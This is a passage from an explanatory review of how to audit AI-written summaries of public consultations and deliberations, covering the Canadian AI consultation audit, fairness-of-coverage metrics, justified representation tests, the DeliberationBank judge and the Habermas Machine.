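Mahajan also looked for features of responses that predict low coverage. The shortest fifth of responses scored an estimated 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, or about a third of a standard deviation. Responses that used more words such as "must" and "essential" scored 0.023 higher on education and 0.025 higher on trust. Responses with hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" also scored slightly higher.

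Unusual responses were covered less well, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Mahajan measured how far each response lay from the centre of its cluster. The most distant 40% scored only 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust. When a regression treated distance as a continuous scale, distance was the strongest predictor of coverage, which fell by 0.083 on education and 0.070 on trust for each standard deviation of distance.

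The first set of estimates has a design problem. The analysis estimates the effect of being short while adjusting for other features of the response, including its word count. Responses in the shortest fifth never have the same word count as those outside it, so there is nothing suitable to compare them with. The estimate for unusual responses has the same flaw, because the analysis also adjusts for distance. Mahajan describes the effects as structural rather than strictly causal, but even that seems too strong, and they are better read as rough associations.

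Short responses such as "Ban it until it's safe" could also score low against almost any text because they give an embedding model little to match. Recalculating the penalty with random responses in place of the official summary would show how much of the penalty comes from the embedding model.

People with low coverage on one topic tended to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both, 154 counted as excluded both times, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan takes this as a sign that some people may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. The overlap could equally reflect what they think, since somebody who rejects AI in schools probably rejects it elsewhere.

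The choice of embedding model also affects how individuals rank. Mahajan repeated the scoring with two other models. Their rankings of participants correlated with the original ranking at 0.752 and 0.857 for education and at 0.665 and 0.761 for trust, where 1 means an identical order. The same clusters tended to do badly with every model, which strengthens the finding about groups.

The models agreed with the original on whether a person was excluded in 86.1% to 91.1% of cases, largely because most people are not excluded under any model. If each model flags about 16% of people, then between 28% and 43% of those flagged by one model are not flagged by the other. Mahajan's accompanying software can generate pages where participants check whether the summary represented them, and some would get a different answer with a different embedding model.

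### How many of the public's ideas survived

The audit also applied precision and recall to phrases, as an approximation of ideas. A program extracted about 2,270 distinct key phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each official summary, then looked for matches between the two sets.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76.7% (23 of 30) | 83.3% (25 of 30) |
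| Recall | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Good-faith compression can produce this gap between precision and recall. Mahajan argues that it should make the two roughly equal, but this is wrong as a general rule. Suppose people raise 100 ideas and a summary has room for ten. If it reports ten of them perfectly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%, the highest possible at that length. We should therefore expect low recall when six sentences condense thousands of phrases.

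The recall figures are also hard to interpret. If each summary phrase could match only one phrase from the public responses, recall could not exceed 30 ÷ 2,272, or 1.3%. The reported 13.2% means that each summary phrase matched about ten response phrases on average. Many of those may be variations on the same idea, but matching word stems can't establish that. The method also gives a phrase used by one person the same weight as a phrase used by hundreds. A more useful version would group the phrases into distinct ideas, count the people behind each, and report which common ideas are missing.

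Surviving phrases could still change in meaning. GPT-4o-mini compared 20 matched phrases on each topic and judged that 15 had kept their meaning, while most of the others had become weaker. In a related check on education, it classed four of the six official sentences as softer or more abstract than the nearest responses, and one as reversing them. That one seems closer to softening than to a reversal, because it says respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, while the nearest responses wanted critical thinking to replace AI-focused training.

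### Whether AI caused the gaps

Mahajan attributes the gaps to a structural property of AI summarisation, but the audit cannot show how much the models contributed to them and how much the officials did. According to ISED, survey software and four language models sorted the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. The department required the system to categorise at least 90% of responses correctly. Staff then drafted the report, paraphrasing some of the models' text and copying some directly. Nobody produced a human-only summary for comparison, and officials have been smoothing over disagreement in consultation reports since long before language models existed.

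The audit also covers only the six sentences on each topic. Elsewhere, the same report says that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, and that critics warned of ethical, environmental and social harms. A critic's views that are missing from the education summary may therefore appear, in very general terms, on the next page, but officials working on education will miss them if they read only their own section.

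Outsiders can't easily trace where a view was lost. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, political scientist Attard-Frost points out that the department did not disclose its prompts, its classification thresholds or how its human reviewers worked. Attard-Frost also complains of a "false consensus" in the report, which does not show how many people held each of the conflicting views.

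*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, from the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, describes a keyword search of all the responses. The search found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Keywords are a crude guide to opinion, since a response that dismisses privacy worries still contains the word "privacy". But the count suggests that concern about AI was widespread, and it gives readers a sense of how common each theme was, which the official report does not.

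*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) found that a different part of the exercise also understated disagreement. Geist, a law professor, used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise 32 reports from the government's expert task force, then compared the results with the official account. The experts disagreed about how far and how fast to regulate AI, but the official account presented trust and safety as a settled objective. Geist had asked the chatbots specifically for areas of disagreement, so different instructions could explain part of the contrast. The summaries do show that models can report disagreement when asked to.

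The Canadian government does not appear to have replied publicly to Mahajan's audit. It came closest when BetaKit asked how the AI system weighted the responses. A spokesperson for the minister pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to strengthen engagement with under-represented groups, but did not explain the weighting.

Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes a group of critics who considered the survey biased towards particular outcomes, boycotted it and set up their own consultation. No coverage score could have detected their absence, because a summary could represent every response perfectly and still leave out people who never responded.

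### A better baseline

The most useful comparison would be with summaries that people write from the same responses, at the same length and for the same readers. Several analysts should write them independently, because one person's summary could be unusually good or bad. If the official summary left out many more critics than theirs did, the sorting or drafting process would be the likely cause. If all the summaries left out the same people, the six-sentence limit would be the more likely cause. Adding summaries that models wrote without human editing would help show what the reviewers contributed.

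Random responses can still serve as a minimum standard if they match the official text in length and style. One way to do this is to have a model rewrite each random selection as six official-sounding sentences, then check that the content hasn't changed. The comparison in the revised abstract already matches length, but not style.

The revision also includes a tougher benchmark, which selects text from some of the submissions and tests how well it covers others. This stops the program from scoring well by choosing text to suit the submissions it is tested on. At the same length as the official summaries, the selected text covered submissions better, both on average and for the worst-covered submissions. This is stronger evidence of avoidable omission than the April comparison, because it shows that better coverage was possible at that length. However, a collection of extracts may be less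 readable than an official summary, and the benchmark relies on the same embedding model, which has trouble with stance.

The cut-off needs replacing too. An auditor could show people a sample of responses alongside the summary, ask whether the summary includes each response's main point, and set the cut-off at the score that best separates the yes answers from the no answers. That cut-off would stay fixed when the summary changed, so a better summary could reduce the number of people counted as excluded.

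## Testing whether groups get their share of a summary

Mahajan scored people individually and then looked for patterns among those with low scores. Other tests deal with groups from the start. Some compare how well a summary covers groups that the tester has already labelled, such as supporters and opponents. A test from voting theory needs no labels and searches for any set of people, above a certain size, who would all have preferred something the summary left out.

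### Comparing labelled groups

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* introduced two measures for labelled groups, both using a different definition of coverage from Mahajan's. As in claim checking, models split the summary into simple sentences and test each one for entailment, but here they test it against each contribution separately. A contribution's coverage is the probability that it supports a sentence, averaged over all the sentences. If a contribution fully supports three of a summary's five sentences and is unrelated to the other two, its coverage is 0.6.

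Equal Coverage is the average gap between each group's coverage and the coverage of everyone together:

Equal Coverage = (|c₁ − c| + |c₂ − c| + … + |cₖ − c|) ÷ number of groups

Here c is the average coverage of all contributions, and c₁ to cₖ are the averages for the separate groups. A score of 0 means that every group has the same coverage, and higher scores are less fair. Suppose a summary of the street-closure comments covers the three groups like this:

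| Group | People | Coverage | Gap from overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Opponents | 3 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Parking bay | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |

Overall coverage is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.42, so Equal Coverage is (0.18 + 0.22 + 0.42) ÷ 3, or about 0.27. Each group's gap counts equally regardless of the group's size, so one resident accounts for about half of the score.

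A summary can get a perfect score of 0 by covering nobody. For example, no comment entails "The council is grateful for all responses", so a summary containing only that sentence would give every group a coverage of 0. Low coverage may also explain why, in the paper, sentences picked at random from the source texts scored at least as well as all 13 language models on all five datasets. Often the only text that supports a randomly picked sentence is the one it came from, so coverage is low for every group and the gaps are small. A tester should therefore report the coverage figures alongside the score.

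A strict entailment model would also mishandle precise counts. No single comment entails "Six of the ten residents supported the closure", so the model would treat one of the most useful sentences in a summary as covering nobody.

The paper's human check supports Equal Coverage, though not strongly. Three people judged each of 25 product-review summaries on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed. Their judgements fitted Equal Coverage better in 17 cases and the proportional measure in eight. But they had to list every unique opinion before judging fairness, which probably steered them towards a standard based on distinct opinions.

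One lopsided summary might be due to chance, so Coverage Parity, the paper's other measure, tests whether a model consistently favors the same groups across many summaries. The tester subtracts the average coverage in each summary from the coverage of each contribution to it, then averages these differences for each group over the whole collection, keeping their signs. The score is the average of the absolute values of the groups' results.

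In the street summary, the opponents' difference is −0.22. If the difference for three opponents of the council's next scheme were +0.22, the two would average to zero. Both summaries would be unfair, but the model would show no consistent lean against opponents. If the opponents' difference were −0.22 in every summary, the average would also be −0.22, and the minus sign would show that the model leaned against them.

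### Which groups models favour

None of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, was the fairest on both measures. Gemma2-27b did best on Equal Coverage and Llama2-70b on Coverage Parity. (The paper's abstract names Claude 3 Sonnet as the fairest, perhaps because it came third on one and second on the other.)

Most of the models over-covered negative product reviews. With tweets, all 13 over-covered left-leaning authors and people who supported the topic under discussion. With news articles, most over-covered right-leaning outlets, and all over-covered articles that took the opposing side. These imbalances were small, with Coverage Parity never above 0.04. Because they reversed between tweets and news, they don't look like a fixed political bias in the models. The reversal also makes a test on news articles a poor way to predict how a model will treat consultation comments.

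On product reviews, models also tended to over-cover whichever side was in the majority. Llama2-70b's coverage of negative reviews was 0.023 above average when most reviews were negative and 0.049 below average when most were positive. The same could happen when a council's consultation attracts a lopsided response.

Larger models do not reliably produce fairer summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) compared 13 open models on news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, using five measures of fairness. Mid-sized models usually had the best balance of scores. The models consistently under-represented centrists. Prompts that told the models to be fair improved some scores, but the summaries then mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

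Training works better than prompting, at least on the measures it targets. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), who also helped develop Equal Coverage, had a model summarise each set of documents three times: once using all the documents, once without some from the group it had over-covered most, and once without some from the group it had under-covered most. They then trained the model to imitate the fairest of the three summaries and avoid the least fair, giving extra weight to examples that countered its overall bias.

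Across three small open models, Equal Coverage improved by 12% to 21% and Coverage Parity by 62% to 73%. The training therefore removed most of the consistent lean but made individual summaries only somewhat more balanced. A council that commissions one summary would mainly get the smaller benefit. An automated judge rated the summaries about as good as before, whereas prompting for fairness had made two of the three models' summaries clearly worse. People who compared 30 pairs of summaries preferred the new method in 18 and a more standard form of fairness training in nine. They did not compare the new method with the untrained models.

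All these measures need group labels. Product reviews come with star ratings, but people who answer a consultation rarely state which group they belong to, and some belong to none. Huang and colleagues gave every article the political rating of its publisher, so a conservative column in a left-leaning newspaper would count as left-leaning.

In the street example, relabeling one resident changes Equal Coverage even though the comments and summary stay the same. Suppose the two outright opponents have a coverage of 0, and the resident who would accept the closure with early deliveries has 0.6. Grouped together, the three average 0.2, as in the table, and Equal Coverage is 0.27. It rises to 0.30 if the tester puts that resident in a separate group, and to 0.34 if the tester counts them as a supporter.

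### Groups that form around a shared preference

Justified representation defines groups by what their members want, so it doesn't need labels. Suppose *n* people share a summary with room for *k* items, such as sentences, statements or questions. A group of at least *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve one item. If all its members want the same thing, the chosen set of items, or slate, should include something that represents them.

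The test looks for a blocking coalition, meaning a group whose members would all be better off with some alternative item. Let u be the value a person places on the alternative and v the value they place on their favourite item in the slate. A group blocks the slate if:

lowest u in the group > highest v in the group

A slate fails if a blocking coalition has at least *n*/*k* members. Auditors measure how close a slate comes to failing by dividing the size of its largest blocking coalition by *n*/*k*. A value of 1 or more is a failure, and lower values are better.

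In the street example, suppose the slate has items about support and the parking bay but nothing from the three opponents. If *k* is 2, a group needs 10/2 = 5 people to deserve an item, so the opponents have no claim, and the value is 3/5 = 0.6. If *k* is 4, a group needs only 2.5 people, so the opponents do have a claim, and the value is 3/2.5 = 1.2. The same omission is acceptable in a very short summary but not in a longer one.

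Finding the largest coalition takes some searching, because people differ in how dissatisfied they are. Imagine that the residents place these values on the slate and on the alternative "Keep the street open to cars":

| Resident | Favourite item in the slate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Opponent B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Opponent who would accept early deliveries | 0.6 | 0.7 |
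| Each of the six supporters | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Resident who wants a parking bay | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The algorithm uses each number in the middle column as a threshold. For each threshold, it counts the people who value the slate at or below it and value the alternative above it. It counts one person at 0.4, two at 0.5, all three opponents at 0.6, and nobody at 0.9. The largest coalition for this alternative therefore has three members. The algorithm repeats the search for every other alternative and keeps the largest result.

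With *m* alternatives, this takes roughly *m* × *n*² steps. A faster version sorts people by how much they value the slate and the alternative, then finds the largest coalition in one pass through the sorted lists. It takes roughly *m* × *n* × log *n* steps. For 300 people and 300 alternatives, that is under a million steps instead of 27 million.

### An audit of questions to experts

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) developed both versions of the algorithm and applied them to deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue and puts questions to a panel of experts. Participants propose far more questions than the panel has time to answer. The researchers audited 12 sessions from three deliberations by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab: eight on reforming American democracy, two on AI chatbots and two on AI agents. Participants proposed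 between 48 and 293 questions per session, and the slates had room for 7 to 11.

Nobody had recorded which questions each participant wanted answered, so the researchers inferred this from the question each participant had proposed. They estimated how much a participant valued any other question by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of the participant's own question. Participants who proposed no question had no influence on the result.

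The researchers compared the questions that moderators had actually chosen with four alternatives. One was a random selection. Another was the best possible selection from the participants' own questions, which they found with an optimisation program. They also had GPT-4o write 100 new slates for each session and reported both the average and the best. The averages across the 12 sessions work out as follows:

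| Slate | Average value (lower is better) | Sessions with a value of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average of 100 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Moderators' choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 100 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Optimal selection of participants' questions | 0.37 | 0 |

The moderators' worst result was 2.23, in a session on chatbots. About 60 of the 293 proposers there would have preferred one particular question to everything on the slate, although a group of 27 was large enough to deserve one. In three sessions, the moderators' slate scored worse than the average random slate.

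The optimal selection beat GPT-4o's best slate in six sessions, including the four with the most questions. GPT-4o's slate won in three, and the other three were ties. A model can beat the optimal selection by writing a question that combines several people's concerns, while the selection program has to use questions as people wrote them.

The researchers chose the optimal selection and the best of 100 model slates using the same score that they then reported, so it is unsurprising that both did well. GPT-4o's average slate is a fairer comparison with the moderators' slates, since the moderators did not have the score to guide them. It did better than theirs in ten of the 12 sessions, which is decent evidence that a model can help, but it still failed the test in three.

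The moderators may also have had good reasons for choices that the score penalises. In the first session on American democracy, the optimal slate included a question about how to change the system so that it benefits all voters. That question is broad enough to be somewhat similar to many others, but an expert could hardly answer it usefully in a few minutes. The moderators' slate included a question about the cost of updating voting machines, which is narrower and much easier to answer.

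### Similar wording and shared preferences

The audit's results depend on whether participants would be as content to hear a similar question as their own. De and colleagues checked their embedding models on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. A duplicate pair scored higher than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time. The best selections under one embedding model also passed the test under two others. These checks show that the models can detect when two questions mean much the same thing, but not that a participant would be content to hear the other question asked. The researchers suggest checking this with participants during a live deliberation.

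Some evidence suggests that similarity tracks preference. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) analysed votes from online deliberations and found that people were more likely to approve statements whose embeddings were close to their own statement's. But the paper notes that people who agree may also tend to write about the same topics in the same style. In that case, the similarity score would predict approval without detecting agreement.

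Similarity scores can fail to distinguish opposing stances. This weakness can inflate an opponent's coverage score, and it matters here too. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real".

A test based on text similarity could miss a blocking coalition. Suppose an opponent's comment, "Do not close the street", has a similarity of 0.9 to "Close the street", which is on the slate, but only 0.7 to another opponent's comment about diverted traffic. The test would count the first opponent as satisfied with the slate and unwilling to join a coalition behind the other comment. If enough opponents wrote this way, a slate containing only statements that support the closure could pass.

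Questions to experts are probably less vulnerable to this problem than opinions. A supporter and an opponent of ranked-choice voting may both be satisfied with a question about how well it has worked elsewhere. In a consultation summary, the positions themselves matter, so an auditor would need votes on the statements or a better way to predict those votes.

### A guaranteed minimum or a proportional share

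Justified representation guarantees large groups a minimum but doesn't determine how the rest of the space is divided. Suppose the street summary has one sentence for the supporters, one for the opponents and two for the one resident concerned about the parking bay. It passes because everyone has a sentence, but that resident gets half the summary while six supporters get a quarter.

The same slate also covers as many people as possible, since it covers all ten. If people either approve or disapprove of each item, a slate that covers as many people as possible always passes the justified representation test. If it failed, *n*/*k* people would all approve of the same missing item but of nothing on the slate. The *k* items on the slate would then cover fewer than *n* people, so at least one of them would be the only approved item for fewer than *n*/*k* people. Replacing that item with the missing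 one would cover more people, which is impossible if the slate already covered as many as it could.

A summary can pass the test without covering as many people as it could. For example, if there is room for two sentences, a summary with one for the supporters and one about the parking bay passes, but it covers seven people when it could cover nine.

Proportionality requires more than either standard. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes *balanced* justified representation, which assigns people to statements in groups of nearly equal size. In the example with four sentences, each sentence can represent only two or three residents. The single supportive sentence can therefore represent at most three supporters, and at least three others must be assigned to a sentence about something else. Those three are enough to deserve their own supportive sentence, so the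 slate fails.

Fish and colleagues use this standard to write summaries as well as to judge them. To produce five statements for 100 people, their system looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, adds it to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the rest. A language model writes the candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. If it did both perfectly, the slate would always satisfy balanced justified representation. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

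In a pilot in August 2024, the system condensed 100 Americans' views on abortion into a slate of five statements, and a new sample of 100 people rated them. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Under this favourable matching, 84 people had a statement that captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", a modest improvement on the 78 when GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the same responses. The researchers also tested each slate against alternative statements from the other. The largest coalition against the system's slate had five members and the largest against the simpler one had nine, both far below the 20 needed to block a slate.

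Space in a summary can be divided more finely by words than by whole statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel to the earlier paper, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If the street summary has 100 words, each resident in effect controls ten. The six supporters have a claim to 60 words and the three opponents to 30. The resident who wants a parking bay would have no claim in a summary of four sentences, but now has ten words, enough for the eight-word sentence "One resident asked for a disabled parking bay".

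Their system did better than four simpler methods on three sets of drug reviews and on comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers sampled 100 alternative statements in each case and checked how many had enough support to block the slate. Between 5% and 19% did for their system, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. However, GPT-4o estimated all the ratings behind these figures, and nobody asked the reviewers or residents for their own ratings.

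In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), requiring a ranking of comments to satisfy justified representation, a condition of fairness to groups, significantly improved representation without lowering the other measures of conversational quality. The comments were about campus protests and came from Remesh, a platform for large group discussions.

But there is still a tension between covering every view and reflecting how many people hold each one. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulated polls in which a published rule chose the arguments that voters saw. When every submission gave proper reasons, the rule covered about as many distinct reasons as random selection, but the arguments it chose had 3.3 times as much endorsement from other participants. The researchers would let each voter adjust the rule, but a council that sends all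 its councillors the same summary has to choose one balance for everyone.

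## Asking people whether a summary represents them

A resident who opposes the street closure can read the council's summary and say whether it mentions any opposition, without needing an embedding model. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of such judgments in a dataset called DeliberationBank.

The dataset covers ten questions. Five have two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five are open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, 3,000 in all. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, six per summary. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5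 on four scales and compared it with another.

| Scale | What the rater judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced and unbiased |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it to make decisions |

The raters' own opinions were not in the material that the models summarised. Their ratings therefore measure whether a summary captures the view of someone who didn't contribute, not whether it relays contributors' views accurately. Suppose an eleventh resident, who never answered the consultation, opposes the street closure because ambulances would have to take a detour. None of the ten comments mentions ambulances, so this resident would give a perfect summary of them a lower rating than a summary that included an invented worry about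 ambulances.

Strangers' ratings are still useful when, for example, a few hundred people answer a consultation and the council may want to know whether the summary also represents residents who did not. But a summary can get a lower rating for reporting the responses faithfully, or a higher one for adding something they don't support.

### A judge trained on the ratings

People cannot rate every summary against every opinion, so Zhu and colleagues trained a program, DeliberationJudge, to predict their ratings. It is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model better suited to scoring text than writing it. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of the four scales. They trained it on the answers of 3,600 raters and kept the other 900 for testing.

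To train on ratings and comparisons together, they left the ratings at 1 to 5, placed the comparisons on a wider scale from −1 to 7, and converted both:

score = (value + 1) ÷ 8

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25, a rating of 3 becomes 0.5 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. One rating point is therefore worth 0.125. (The training method was also supposed to limit the pull of careless ratings, but with the researchers' settings it does so only for errors above 1, which cannot occur on a scale from 0 to 1.)

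DeliberationJudge's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next best judge in that test. The lead shrank when the general-purpose models received a few rated examples. On representativeness, GPT-5 with five examples reached 0.37, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

Without examples, no general-purpose model exceeded 0.4 on any scale. Larger models did better than small ones, but even the best reached only 0.30 to 0.35 when rating representativeness. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such models are not good enough to judge summaries unaided. Part of the shortfall is probably due to noise in the human ratings, though. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, and two people with the same opinion might easily give the same summary a 3 and a 4. If two such people's ratings correlate at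 *r*, even a perfect judge's ratings could correlate with either person's at no more than √*r*, which would be 0.6 if *r* were 0.36. DeliberationBank has no repeat ratings from which to calculate *r*, so it is unclear how far below the limit any judge fell.

DeliberationJudge probably also benefited from being tested on the same ten questions it was trained on, since it could learn which topics tend to attract high ratings. When the researchers tried it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. A council consulting on a new subject would need new human ratings before relying on this judge.

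### Scores for 18 models

Zhu and colleagues used DeliberationJudge to score 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on summaries of between 10 and 300 opinions. This time the judge compared each summary with the opinions of people who had contributed to it. GPT-5-mini had the highest average across the four scales, at 0.622 (about 4.0 out of 5 when converted back to ratings), and the small Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, at 0.550 (about 3.4). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of the top score. Larger models tended to score higher, but not consistently. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.583, almost the same as the 0.584 of a model in the same family with eight times as many parameters.

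The judge's exact ranking of the models deserves little trust. For the five models whose summaries people had rated, the judge's ranking on representativeness correlated with the human ranking at 0.60. A random order of the five would correlate at least that strongly 17.5% of the time.

Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that models make poor use of larger collections. The rise is more surprising, because a test of fidelity to contributors should usually favour smaller batches, where the summary has more room for each person. The judge may have favoured larger batches because it learned from people who had not contributed opinions, and they are more likely to find their own views in a summary that draws on a hundred people. The averages also include informativeness, which could account for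 some of the rise.

### Two kinds of minority

For two of the questions, on US tariffs and on AI in people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and tested how well summaries represented minorities. They defined a minority in two ways.

One way to identify participants with minority opinions was to ask them whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

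The other was to look for statistically unusual opinions with a measure called the local outlier factor. A program works out how densely other opinions surround each opinion's embedding. It then makes the same calculation for the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours:

local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours ÷ density around the opinion

If the density is 6 around the neighbours and 3 around the opinion, the factor is 2. A factor above 1 means the opinion is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers calculated the factor separately for people who expected tariffs to have a positive effect, a negative effect or neither, and within clusters of similar answers for AI. They counted the 10% of opinions with the highest factors in each group as unusual.

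DeliberationJudge gave both kinds of minority lower scores for representativeness than everyone else:

| Minority | Question | Gap on the 0–1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-described | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Statistically unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Statistically unusual | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.32 |
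| Randomly chosen people | Both | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 to 0.02 |

The researchers repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten original questions. The gap averaged 0.036 and varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040.

A gap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 is slightly more than the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models' overall scores. An average loss of 0.64 rating points could mean that everyone in the minority felt slightly less well represented, or that 84% of them lost nothing while 16% fell from "fully represented" to "not represented" (0.16 × 4 = 0.64). The second case would be much more serious, but the published averages don't show which happened. The other gaps are no more than about a third of a rating point, and the smallest would be hard to notice in any one summary.

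The two kinds of minority were mostly different people. Zhu and colleagues divided the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one, which gave 9.0% for tariffs and 9.6% for AI. Two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of the participants would score about 5% by chance.

Their examples suggest why the groups differ. One participant who considered their own opinion a minority view wrote that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do, but many others had written the same. Another, whose opinion was statistically unusual, used AI to help ferment kombucha but did not consider this a minority opinion. A summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out the kombucha, so part of the gap for unusual opinions may reflect sensible editing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overlook people who consider themselves in the minority because those people write with less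 confidence. The Canadian audit found slightly better coverage for responses with hedges such as "perhaps", so that explanation needs testing.

All these gaps come from DeliberationJudge's predictions. The random groups show that the size of the minority did not create the gap, but they can't rule out a fault in the judge. The same gap would appear if the judge tends to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The researchers could check this by scoring the same opinions against summaries written to include them.

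The models also had no instruction to protect minority views. Their task was to write an overall summary, using percentages instead of head counts. The gaps therefore reflect the models' default behavior, and a better prompt might reduce them. Not every gap is unfair, since a proportional summary will leave out more of a small group's reasons.

### A machine that writes for approval

Another approach is to have people rate a text based on their own opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, did this with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to write a statement that a divided group will endorse. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

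Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants rate and rank themselves. They then write critiques of the group's favourite, and the machine uses these to draft revised statements.

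Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. In three other sets of groups, 64% to 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the initial one. People might like a revision merely because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements used them. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

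The researchers also measured how much weight the machine gave to minorities. For each question, they embedded a sentence that agreed with a proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. Any other text then has a position along that line. They modelled the position of a group statement as a mixture:

statement = (1 − *w*) × majority position + *w* × minority position

Here *w* is the minority's weight. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the machine adjusts the statement.

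Whether this over-weighting is a fault depends on the standard. The initial statements satisfy proportionality, while the revised ones come closer to giving both sides equal space. The over-weighting shows that a system can respond to complaints from people who feel left out, and that whoever complains may gain influence.

The measure is approximate. Participants' positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the stances they had reported, so the line captures about 41% of the variation in stance. It also measures which way a statement leans, but not what the statement includes. "The council should weigh the benefits of a closure against its costs" might fall between supporters and opponents of the street closure without giving any reason from either side.

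### Why people endorse things they did not say

Endorsement is an imperfect test of fidelity. People presumably know their own views, but they can agree with a statement without recognising it as an account of what they said. All ten residents might endorse "The street should be safe and pleasant for everyone", although none of them wrote it and it conceals the disagreement over cars. Conversely, "Six residents supported the closure and three opposed it" is accurate, but it contains no opinion for a participant to agree with.

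The way the Habermas Machine selects statements adds to the problem. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, the machine infers people's preferences among its drafts instead of asking for them. The voting rule favours drafts that the model predicts people will like, so a pleasing sentence can win even if no contribution supports it.

Tessler and colleagues had 155 outsiders compare the machine's statements with those by human mediators. The outsiders found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their judgements showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. People therefore endorsed the machine's statements more, but the comparison did not show that those statements were fairer summaries.

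People also change their minds during the process. In 30.1% of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups did not converge in this way when people only read and rated one another's opinions. In 66.6% of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. That is a success for mediation, but an official who read only the final statement would not learn how divided the group had been at the start.

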